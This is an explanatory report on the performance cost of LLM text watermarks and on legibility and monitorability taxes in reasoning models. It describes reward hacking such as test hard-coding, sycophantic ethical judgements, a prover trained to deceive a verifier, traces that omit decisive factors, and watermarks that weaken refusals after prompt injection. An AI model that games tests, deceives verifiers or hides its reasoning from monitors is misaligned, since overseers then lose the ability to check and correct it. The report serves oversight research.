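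The largest drop was on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The marked model scored 3.7 points lower at both temperatures, a difference of six problems. The researchers examined the problems that only the marked model failed and found that each program used a type such as "List" without importing it.

One unlucky key could produce this pattern. The keyed numbers for a token depend on the three tokens before it, and many answers open a block of code with the same few symbols. The key then pushes the next choice the same way in each of them, so a key that makes skipping the import line more likely will do so repeatedly. *TextSeal* has two keys, but by default it uses one for 90% of tokens. The average over keys would not change, but a provider with an unlucky key would leave the line out too often for every customer.

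A second experiment fits this explanation. The researchers ran each of five benchmarks with five different keys and compared the scores with those from five unmarked runs. They also tried leaving repeated windows unmarked (masking). The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs. The last column is a rough estimate of the smallest drop that five runs with the unmasked watermark would probably reveal.

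| Benchmark | No watermark | Watermark | Watermark with masking | Smallest drop likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 41.0 ± 1.2 | 40.6 ± 1.2 | 40.8 ± 0.9 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.9 ± 0.3 | 95.6 ± 0.3 | 95.9 ± 0.3 | 0.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 97.1 ± 0.9 | 97.6 ± 2.4 | 97.8 ± 0.7 | 4.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.2 ± 0.6 | 49.8 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.6 | 1.1 |
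| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.6 ± 0.5 | 87.1 ± 1.6 | 87.8 ± 0.6 | 2.6 |

The average score on HumanEval no longer dropped, but scores varied more between keys than between unmarked runs. The same happened on MMLU. Masking removed the extra variation on both. This is only suggestive, because five runs are too few to measure a spread precisely and the other three benchmarks show no such increase. If it holds up, a watermark can make the score under the one key in use less predictable without changing the model's expected score.

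The set-up of a benchmark can affect scores far more than the watermark does. On MMLU, the same model scored about 50% in the main experiment and 87% in the repeat, presumably because the software extracted its answers differently. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the watermarked model scored 0.2 points higher than the unmarked one at the lower temperature and 1.8 points lower at the higher temperature in the main experiment. The repeated runs didn't include SimpleQA, so there is no estimate of how much its scores vary by chance.

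OpenAI tested a much stronger model, Astra, with textGrain switched on. 樊 reports that the company found no practically meaningful loss on several established benchmarks, but gives no scores or sample sizes. OpenAI also decides how much loss counts as "practically meaningful". A single benchmark can miss fairly large losses. If a model scores about 80% on 500 questions, comparing one run with the watermark to one without would probably miss any drop smaller than 7 points, unless the analysis compared the two runs question by question.

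### A measurable loss in long reasoning

Meta's researchers did find a loss in another experiment, which they had designed to test whether a model trained on watermarked text picks up the watermark. To make the training data, they had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 write 5,000 solutions to mathematics problems under each of three watermarks, and 5,000 with none. They kept a solution only if the reasoning finished, the final answer was correct and in the required place, and no 100-character passage appeared three or more times.

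| Watermark | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 48.0% |
| SynthID-Text | 48.2% |
| TextSeal | 47.0% |
| Aaronson's scheme | 39.8% |

Aaronson's scheme lost 8 points, and chance would rarely account for a difference of more than 2 in samples of this size. The likely cause is the looping that repeated windows can trigger, although Meta's researchers don't report how many solutions failed at each step of the filter.

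SynthID-Text and *TextSeal* both keep some randomness when a phrase recurs, and neither showed a loss larger than chance could explain. The experiment is therefore good evidence both that the problem is real and that the remedies work.

The solutions that passed were no worse as training data. A small model solved 78.8% of GSM8K's test problems after training on 1,991 of them without a watermark, and between 77.7% and 81.0% after training on the same number with one of the watermarks. The test has 1,319 problems, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

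A smaller drawback may be that watermarked models use more computing. In the study with 6,000 questions, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning before each answer averaged 240 tokens with the watermark and 207 without it. The marked reasoning was longer in all five languages, by between 5% in Japanese and 28% in Hindi. Meta's researchers put this down to chance, but they don't give the spread of lengths that would settle the question, and they used only one key. If the effect is real, the model needed about 10% more tokens per question, including the answer. Anthropic says its watermark produces no extra tokens, but that covers only the marking step. To find out whether marked answers run longer, their lengths have to be compared with those of unmarked answers.

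### Schemes that change the probabilities

Performance losses are easier to explain when a watermark distorts the model's probabilities, as the green list does. Readers of prose may never notice the substitutions, since most are harmless, but substitutions in mathematics and code are more likely to cause errors.

Suppose a calculation has 100 digits, and each time the model gives the right digit a probability of 99.9% and one wrong digit 0.1%. Without a watermark, all 100 digits are right 90% of the time. Now add a green list that covers half the vocabulary and has a bias of 2. If the wrong digit is green and the right one red, the chance of an error at that point rises to 0.73%. Averaged over all the possible lists it is 0.24%, and the chance of getting all 100 digits right falls to 79%. A distortion-free watermark would leave it at 90% on average over keys. (In practice, a model that reasons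 at length may notice and correct some of its errors under either scheme.)

In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. They chose each method's settings by searching on a common dataset, which matters because a watermark can look harmless just because its designer made it weak. They found a clear trade-off between the watermark's detectability and how well the output served its purpose. This trade-off varied with the task and the level of entropy, and the methods struggled to do consistently well at all three levels. A provider who tests a watermark only on open-ended prose therefore learns little about how it will perform on code.

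Puccetti (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission. He reviewed the research as an independent expert and concluded that marking methods do not significantly lower text quality. However, he was assessing five families of methods, and three of them (metadata, logs kept by the provider, and detectors that look for the typical style of AI text) do not change the text. He finished the manuscript in January 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their text watermarks. His conclusion is compatible with that of Qin and colleagues if the losses are small across all methods and uses but larger for some watermarks on some tasks.

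### Refusals and tool calls

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a watermark could interfere with this even if the prose stays just as good. Verma and colleagues tested the green list and Aaronson's scheme on four models. Some models became more helpful but less safe, while others became so cautious that they were less helpful. The researchers then had the model write two to four watermarked answers and kept the one that a separate model scored highest. This restored or improved on the original behaviour, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

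Aaronson's scheme preserves a model's refusal rate only on average over keys, and under a single key the change can be drastic. Suppose a model's first word decides whether it refuses ("Sorry") or complies ("Sure"), and let p be the probability of "Sorry". In many chat systems, the tokens just before the first word are the same in every conversation, because they mark the start of the model's turn. The key then assigns the same random numbers to the two words every time. If E₁ and E₂ are the values of −ln R for "Sorry" and "Sure", the race between them ends in a refusal when E₁/p is smaller than E₂/(1 − p), which is the same as

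p > E₁ / (E₁ + E₂)

The right-hand side is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 across all possible keys, but it is constant under any one key. If it is 0.5, the model always refuses any request that it would otherwise refuse more than half the time. For one key in ten, it is above 0.9, and the model always complies with a request that it would normally refuse nine times out of ten.

The effect can also help the provider. Without a watermark, someone who made that request ten times would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once. With Aaronson's scheme, all ten attempts would fail for nine keys in ten.

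SynthID-Text would tilt the choice less, because its tournament leaves part of the outcome to chance. Many current models also reason before they answer, so the decision to refuse no longer depends on one word in a fixed position. A provider could avoid this problem by leaving the first few words unmarked. It could also test refusals under the exact key it plans to use, because results averaged over many keys may not hold for that key.

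For Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, Andrea Siposova tested the distortion-free version of SynthID-Text on six models in September 2026, examining refusals and tool calls, in which a model operates other software. The watermark changed whether tool calls were correct, and it weakened refusals when the model had read a prompt injection, a malicious instruction planted in its input. The changes depended on the model and the key. Some went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the overall score, so Siposova also counted how often runs with and without the watermark disagreed.

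Two ordinary runs of a model that refuses a request 90% of the time will disagree in 18% of cases, so disagreement alone does not show harm. Siposova compared the watermark with a change of temperature, and on some models the watermark altered more decisions. A second unmarked run at the same temperature would be a better comparison, because it differs only in its random numbers. Lasso has a commercial interest in finding such risks because it sells security software for AI agents, while the watermarks' designers would benefit if none were found.

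*TextSeal* also includes a small check on refusals. Of the 6,000 questions, the model refused 21 only with the watermark and 15 only without it, a difference well within chance. The study would probably have missed a rise in the refusal rate from 0.6% to 0.8%. It also used everyday questions that hardly any model would refuse, so the result has little bearing on dangerous requests.

### From the tests to Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

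The main commercial systems, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, all use watermarks that their providers describe as leaving the model's probabilities unchanged on average, so the losses from green lists don't apply to them. The 8-point loss in long reasoning doesn't directly apply either, because it came from a version of Aaronson's scheme that none of the three uses. SynthID-Text showed no loss in the same experiment.

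The reassuring results also have limits, because they come mostly from short tasks. DeepMind tested the live product, but in 2024 Gemini mostly answered questions in a chat window. Meta's studies used short answers and allowed at most 3,000 tokens of reasoning, whereas current models may work on a task for hours. In a task of 500 steps, a 0.1% loss in the chance of completing each step would cut the success rate by 39%, and none of the benchmarks above could reliably detect a loss that small. The theory gives no reason to expect such a loss from a correctly built distortion-free watermark, but if a software error introduced one, it would affect long tasks most.

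Watermarking may also reduce variety less in stronger models. Meta's researchers point out that reinforcement learning, which is used to train modern reasoning models, already leaves them with little entropy. This limits both the loss of variety and the strength of the watermark.

For the newest systems, outsiders mostly have to rely on the providers' own claims. Anthropic reports that internal testing found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gives no figures. Mistral says its Keyrings watermark preserves output quality.

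OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, is the easiest for outsiders to test. Rijo reports that customers who use certain OpenAI models through the API can switch it on or off, and that the company plans to release it as open source. A researcher could give the same model the same questions with and without the watermark. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 79%, they would need about 25,000 answers with the watermark and 25,000 without it, or fewer if they compared the answers question by question.

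## The view that readable reasoning lowers accuracy

Making a model reason readably is a bigger intervention than watermarking its text. A watermark only changes how the sampler draws from the model's probabilities, whereas readable reasoning usually requires training that changes the probabilities themselves. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. If the text that best leads to a correct answer is hard to follow, a reward for clarity will pull the model away from it.

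Part of this argument is mathematical. Readable ways of reasoning are a subset of all ways of reasoning, so the best readable one can't be more accurate than the best one overall. But training never finds the best possible model, and requiring readability might help in practice, for instance by discouraging rambling, so only experiments can show how the requirement affects accuracy.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

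Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, measured the accuracy lost to readable reasoning at OpenAI. They called the loss a "legibility tax", citing an earlier essay on "alignment taxes" by co-author Jan Leike. They began by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

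The researchers then tried to keep the solutions checkable by training two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The verifier has about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky, which means it should aim for high scores with correct solutions or with wrong ones. Without the sneaky role, the verifier might learn to give high scores to any solution that looks tidy.

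Ideally, the verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover, all of them correct (completeness), and rejects every wrong solution that any similar prover could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to its strategy first, has an equilibrium exactly when both properties can hold. Real models only approximate this, over several rounds of training:

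1. The researchers train a fresh verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, written by the starting model and by the provers from earlier rounds. The verifier learns to score a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same problem.
2. They train a fresh prover in both roles, using the verifier's scores in the reward.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the next verifier's training data, so that a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

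For the reward, they subtract the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem. With made-up scores, it works like this:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| wrong and convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| correct but unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| wrong and unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

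OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, shows how the sneaky prover changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but gave 9 × 5 as 36. By the third round, it made a less obvious mistake: it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then calculated correctly from there and got 75.

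Kirchner and colleagues tested whether text that a small model can check is also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgements after excluding four contractors who did no better than chance. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. The contractors judged the helpful prover's final solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from derivations written by people.

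The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively. OpenAI says that checkability training improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone, which would mean that the starting model's accuracy was about 40%.

### What the 20-point gap includes

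Some of the gap may come from how Kirchner and colleagues set up the game. In the table, a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing gets a lower reward (−1) than a wrong but convincing one. They put convincingness first because it made training work better. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the two provers soon developed different styles, and a small model could tell their solutions apart without checking any mathematics. They didn't test those solutions on people, so the loss of accuracy under that reward is unknown.

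The two roles also shared one set of weights. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same network was learning to write wrong answers.

The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than usual. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, one prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations" and then answered 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

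They also acknowledge that their measurement may overstate the loss, because the model had to do all its reasoning in the checkable solution. With a current reasoning model, a developer could ask for a clear answer without constraining the reasoning trace. The problems were also easy by today's standards. The model in Meta's repeated watermark tests solved about 96% of problems from the same collection, so a 20-point gap from 2024 is a poor guide to how much legibility would reduce accuracy now.

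A less accurate model can also be just as useful if people check its answers. Suppose one model solves 80 of 100 problems and a more checkable model solves 60, and judges misjudge 40% of the first model's solutions and 20% of the second's. (These misjudgment rates are made up, but their ratio is close to OpenAI's.) The judges would then accept 48 correct solutions and 8 wrong ones from each model. If they misjudged only 20% and 10%, they would accept 4 wrong solutions from each, but 64 correct ones from the first model and 54 from the second. In this example, the lower accuracy matters most when readers are already good at checking or don't check at all.

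### One language or two

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had the same problem with a full-scale reasoning model. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained with rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. R1-Zero became good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward:

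reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

If the target language is English, a trace with 95 English words out of 100 earns a reward of 0.95. To measure how this reward affects accuracy, DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the language consistent throughout training. With the reward, scores on a mathematics benchmark were comparable and scores on a coding benchmark were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people preferred the more readable text.

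R1 itself can't isolate the effect, because DeepSeek changed several things between versions. It first trained the model on several thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with the language reward, and then went through further rounds of training on more varied tasks. The scores, in percent, moved as follows:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After training with the language reward | Final R1 |
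|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (competition mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Supporters of this view can point to the 19-point drop on AIME after training on readable examples, and to the two benchmarks on which the final R1 still scored below R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the AIME drop to the small number of examples. The final R1 also scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME and much higher on programming, so other training could outweigh any accuracy lost to readability.

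In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested QwQ-32B-Preview, an English-Chinese reasoning model that switched languages in 77% of its answers to Chinese mathematics problems. An earlier model in the same family, trained on human examples and preferences instead of checked answers, did so in only 9%. When the researchers blocked English words, forcing QwQ to reason entirely in Chinese, its accuracy on 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points.

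Some switches between Chinese and English had an obvious use. The English word "undefined" takes one token and has a precise mathematical meaning, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens and are more ambiguous. But on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model did better when it could use only Chinese. Li and colleagues concluded that switching was useful but that the model did not always switch at the right times. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help, and guiding the model with it raised accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

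Blocking words in a finished model probably overstates how much a language rule lowers accuracy, because the model has had no chance to learn to work under the rule. That may be why the loss was larger than the one DeepSeek found when it trained a model under the rule. *x1* (2026), which studied a model that can change its reasoning language, found a much weaker association. On a multilingual version of AIME, answers had a net benefit of 0.85% when they mixed languages more than the original model's answers did, and 0.11% when they mixed them less. On easier mathematics, the figures were 0.26% and 0.21%.

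Language mixing is also a mild form of illegibility, since a bilingual person or a language model monitoring the trace can follow it. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on only 0.6% of problems posed in English, so English-speaking readers would seldom have noticed. A rule against mixing languages may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat without making the reasoning much easier to audit.

### Whether hard-to-read traces work better

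Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared different kinds of reasoning traces as training data. They trained four small models on the same questions about the timing of events, with different kinds of reasoning attached. They also asked 100 people to rate the traces, with 25 people rating each kind.

| Reasoning used for training | Average rating for clarity and faithfulness (out of 5) |
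|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 3.4 |
| summaries of those traces | 4.5 |
| explanations written afterwards | 4.3 |
| short, correct traces built by a program | 4.8 |

People rated R1's traces lowest and found them the most tiring to read, but training on them produced the most accurate model in three of four cases. The program's traces were the clearest and among the least useful for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should give users a separate explanation and use the traces only to improve performance.

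The experiment shows that a clearer trace can be less useful, but it doesn't show that being hard to read makes a trace more useful. R1's traces contain false starts and repeated checks, while the summaries had to be under 100 words and the program's traces only extracted the relevant facts. The small models may have learned from R1's extra working, which a clearer trace could also include.

For automated auditing, the more relevant reader is a weaker model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. For each trace that had led to a correct answer, they gave two small models about the first 2% of its steps, then progressively more, and asked them to finish the problem each time. They call the small models'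 average accuracy over all these lengths "transfer utility", which is higher when a trace's steps help the small models early on.

These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

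Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and they write in their abstract that traces from the best-performing models rank lowest. The two most accurate models do rank low. GPT-OSS-120B is 11th of 12, and GPT-OSS-20B, with 76% accuracy, is ninth. But the next most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, rank first and third. The correlation calculated from the models' overall rankings is only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

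The clearer trade-off is between transfer utility and brevity. Longer traces tended to help the small models more, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. For these models, legibility seems to increase computation more than it reduces accuracy, so it is closer to a monitorability tax.

Transfer utility also predicted how well weak models could monitor strong ones on mathematics problems. Roytburg and colleagues had small models look for traces with wrong answers and scored them by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls if the monitor misses errors or raises false alarms. On problems that most of the 12 models had failed, monitors scored 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1's traces, 0.80 with Kimi's and 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared when the researchers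 controlled for length. They suggest that the monitors lacked the scientific knowledge to judge those traces, however clear the steps were.

### Seventeen bits per token

A more fundamental reason to expect lower accuracy is that words may carry too little information for a model's reasoning. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. The model's internal state at each position is a list of thousands of numbers. A state of 4,096 numbers, stored in 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. A model that could pass this state directly to its next step might reason better than one that has to put everything into words.

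The comparison exaggerates the loss, because a language model keeps much of its internal state when it writes a token. Each of the model's layers can use what the layer below it computed at earlier positions. But the top layer's results can return to the bottom layer only through the token the model writes, so a model with 60 layers can carry out only a limited chain of dependent steps before writing a token.

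The case for reasoning without words is strongest for problems that involve searching among many possibilities. In a maze with 50 plausible routes, a model would need many tokens to record how promising each one looks. In a long calculation, it may need to carry forward only an intermediate result such as 486, and any number below 1,000 fits into 10 bits.

Researchers have built models that do this, under the name latent reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general method. Where an ordinary model would choose a token, a latent reasoner feeds its internal state back in as the next input:

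hₜ = F(prompt, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

F is the model, hₜ is the internal state after step t, and g either passes the state on unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of steps, the model goes back to ordinary tokens and writes its answer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which studies how to detect bad intentions in these models, attributes both their efficiency and their danger to this design, because reasoning in internal states avoids the bottleneck of the vocabulary but leaves no text to read.

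*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, says a system called COCONUT showed that one internal state can hold several lines of reasoning at once. In the maze, COCONUT could keep several routes open and extend them together. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, describes theoretical work in which this kind of parallel search far outperforms reasoning one step at a time. It also reports a proof that a latent reasoner whose state is very certain can carry out steps precisely but explores less.

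These results show what an internal state can hold, but a trained model may not learn to use that capacity. COCONUT learns by gradually replacing parts of written reasoning with internal states, and a second system, CODI, learns to compress written reasoning into them. Both therefore start from the written reasoning that latent reasoning is supposed to surpass. To show that readable reasoning lowers accuracy, a latent reasoning model would have to be more accurate on hard problems than a model of the same size that reasons in writing, using the same amount of computing. If it only matched that model's accuracy in fewer steps, written reasoning would be slower but no less accurate.

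### Solve first, explain afterwards

A developer might avoid the loss of accuracy by separating the reasoning that finds an answer from the text that explains it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model reason without constraints on readability and training a second to turn the result into a clear proof. They also thought this might be safer, since training pressure on the reasoning itself could teach a model to hide its intentions.

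Kim and Lee first trained a solver only to get answers right, and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for a small verifier. As in the original game, the translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer. To make this easier, the researchers give it the right answer to avoid.

In its ordinary role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer, even if it is wrong. A more convincing proof raises the translator's reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong, so the translator has no incentive to make the solver's mistakes look sound. Kim and Lee proved that at the equilibria of this idealised game, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and writes checkable proofs.

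They tested the method with Llama-2-7b-chat as both solver and translator, and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. On 1,024 grade-school mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| before training | 9.6% |
| solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| solver with translator | 56.9% |
| single prover trained for both | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy fell by at most one problem in 1,024. The single prover, trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues', lost nearly 35 points. That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may have been another main cause of its low score.

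It is less clear how legible the translations are. Kim and Lee didn't test them on people, and their evidence that legibility improved is a set of samples in which the text became shorter and more structured. They trained for only two rounds. The translator also adds computation, since a second model must read and rewrite the solution for every answer that someone may want to check.

A translation also doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer, so the steps in between can all be new. Suppose the solver guesses that Shawna's father is 45 because it has seen the problem before. The translator can write out 3 × 3 = 9 and 9 × 5 = 45, and the proof will be valid even though the solver never did the calculation.

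A solution that can be checked is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. A mathematician can accept a proof without knowing how its author found it. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility similarly, as what lets a reader check a solution regardless of the reasoning behind it.

A translator model's explanation of another model's reasoning isn't enough to establish why that model acted as it did. If a programming model passes its tests by hard-coding the expected results, a translator rewarded for convincing explanations might describe a sensible algorithm instead. Users of commercial models already face a similar problem because, as Roytburg and colleagues note, providers release only summaries of the reasoning. To catch the hard-coding, a monitor would need the program itself or the programming model's original reasoning trace, and the trace would help only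 if the monitor could read it.

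## The view that reasoning stays readable at little cost

Supporters of this view argue that useful reasoning traces are mostly a by-product of solving hard problems. The model has to write down intermediate results for its own use, and a monitor can read them too. The monitor only has to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it will hard-code the answers to a test, and this requires less than the checkable solutions behind the legibility tax. If the developer leaves the trace alone, the main cost is computing.

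### Need and habit

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base the argument on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models at the time. In a Transformer, results can return to the bottom layer only through the text. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model with 60 layers can carry out one step per layer. The calculation takes at least 17 passes through the layers, so the model has to carry a result forward through the text at least 16 times, using the trace as its working memory.

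People can usually understand a model's reasoning trace because the model learns from human writing long before it learns to solve problems by trial and error. Rewarding a model for correct answers also does not train it to keep bad intentions out of its trace. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their tests.

But 16 tokens is a very low minimum. A model that writes 5,000 tokens on the same problem may not need most of them, and a change in training could stop it from writing them. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. Even when a model must think out loud, only some of its reasoning has to appear in the text. It could write out the harmless part and do the incriminating part internally. Some harmful acts also take hardly any reasoning, such as deleting a database with one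 command.

### What a necessary trace can leave out

Earlier failures of monitoring came mostly from easy questions, where the model could have chosen its answer first and made up the reasoning afterwards. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that can't be explained this way. They gave the model Qwen3-8B patient records with 22 details each and asked it to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses. In the relevant cases, the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a reasoning trace.

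The researchers removed one detail at a time and measured how often the model was still right. Suppose it is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. At least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, then depend on that detail. If 5% of the correct answers have a trace that uses it, the monitorability score is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25.

Among cases where the detail raised accuracy by more than 8 points, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning traces almost never used either detail, so both scores were close to zero.

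Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model reasoned first and took the patient's sex into account only at the end. They took traces written without the detail, stopped each one where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the detail there. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore worked through the written reasoning without being visible in it.

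Bürger and colleagues expect monitors to do better when a behaviour requires many consecutive steps devoted to it. Planning to steal data might require such steps, whereas a bias can slightly influence each of a hundred steps. They haven't tested this, and they studied harmless tasks on models with at most 31 billion parameters. Still, their result weakens the argument from necessity, because a model can need its trace to reach an answer and still omit a major reason for that answer from the trace.

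### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) takes a more practical approach and measures monitorability directly. The company built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the trace that the hint changed the answer.
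- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems, and ask whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the monitor can predict a measurable feature of the output, such as cheating on a programming task.

The results appear as a score called g-mean². Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, use the same score and define it as

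g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The score multiplies the share of cheating a monitor catches by the share of honest work it clears, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags work at random half the time scores 0.25. This stops a monitor from scoring well just by flagging nearly everything, but a good score doesn't make a monitor ready for use. A monitor with 80% on both rates scores 0.64, but if one task in 1,000 involves cheating, it would raise about 250 false alarms for each case it caught.

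OpenAI tested its own reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, and three from other companies: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. It found most of them fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitoring the reasoning trace worked much better than monitoring only the model's actions and final output. One exception was a test of whether models bend their ethical judgements to please the user, where monitorability was very low. That fits the distinction between need and habit, since agreeing with someone takes little reasoning.

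Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped, especially when it could read the model's reasoning trace. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours the ones that earn rewards, did not materially reduce monitorability in either of the two large training runs that OpenAI examined. Monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. However, OpenAI examined only two runs and didn't rule out harm from much longer ones.

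A developer can also improve monitorability after a model has answered. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let the monitor read the new reasoning. This raised monitorability scores, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. Showing the monitor only the models' replies helped less than showing it the reasoning behind them. If a provider asked a follow-up about 1% of answers, and each follow-up took as much computing as the original answer, total computing would rise by only 1%.

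### A smaller model that thinks longer

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A larger model does more computing for every token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. At equal accuracy, a small model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly.

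The computing needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens. In a hypothetical example, a large model answers a question in 1,000 tokens, and a model a tenth of its size needs 12,000 to be equally accurate, so the small model uses 1.2 times as much computing. OpenAI calls this kind of extra computing a monitorability tax, but its account gives no single figure for it. The real amount would depend on the two models and on how hard the large one would otherwise have reasoned.

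The tax can also appear as lost accuracy. The large model would have been slightly more accurate than the small one if the developer had used the extra 20% to let it reason for longer. OpenAI describes this as a small loss of capability in return for much better monitorability.

The experiment leaves out waiting time. The small model generates its 12,000 tokens one after another, so unless it generates each one twelve times as fast, the user waits longer. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern of the others. The accuracy tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the small models might do relatively worse on unfamiliar work.

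### The gains a developer gives up

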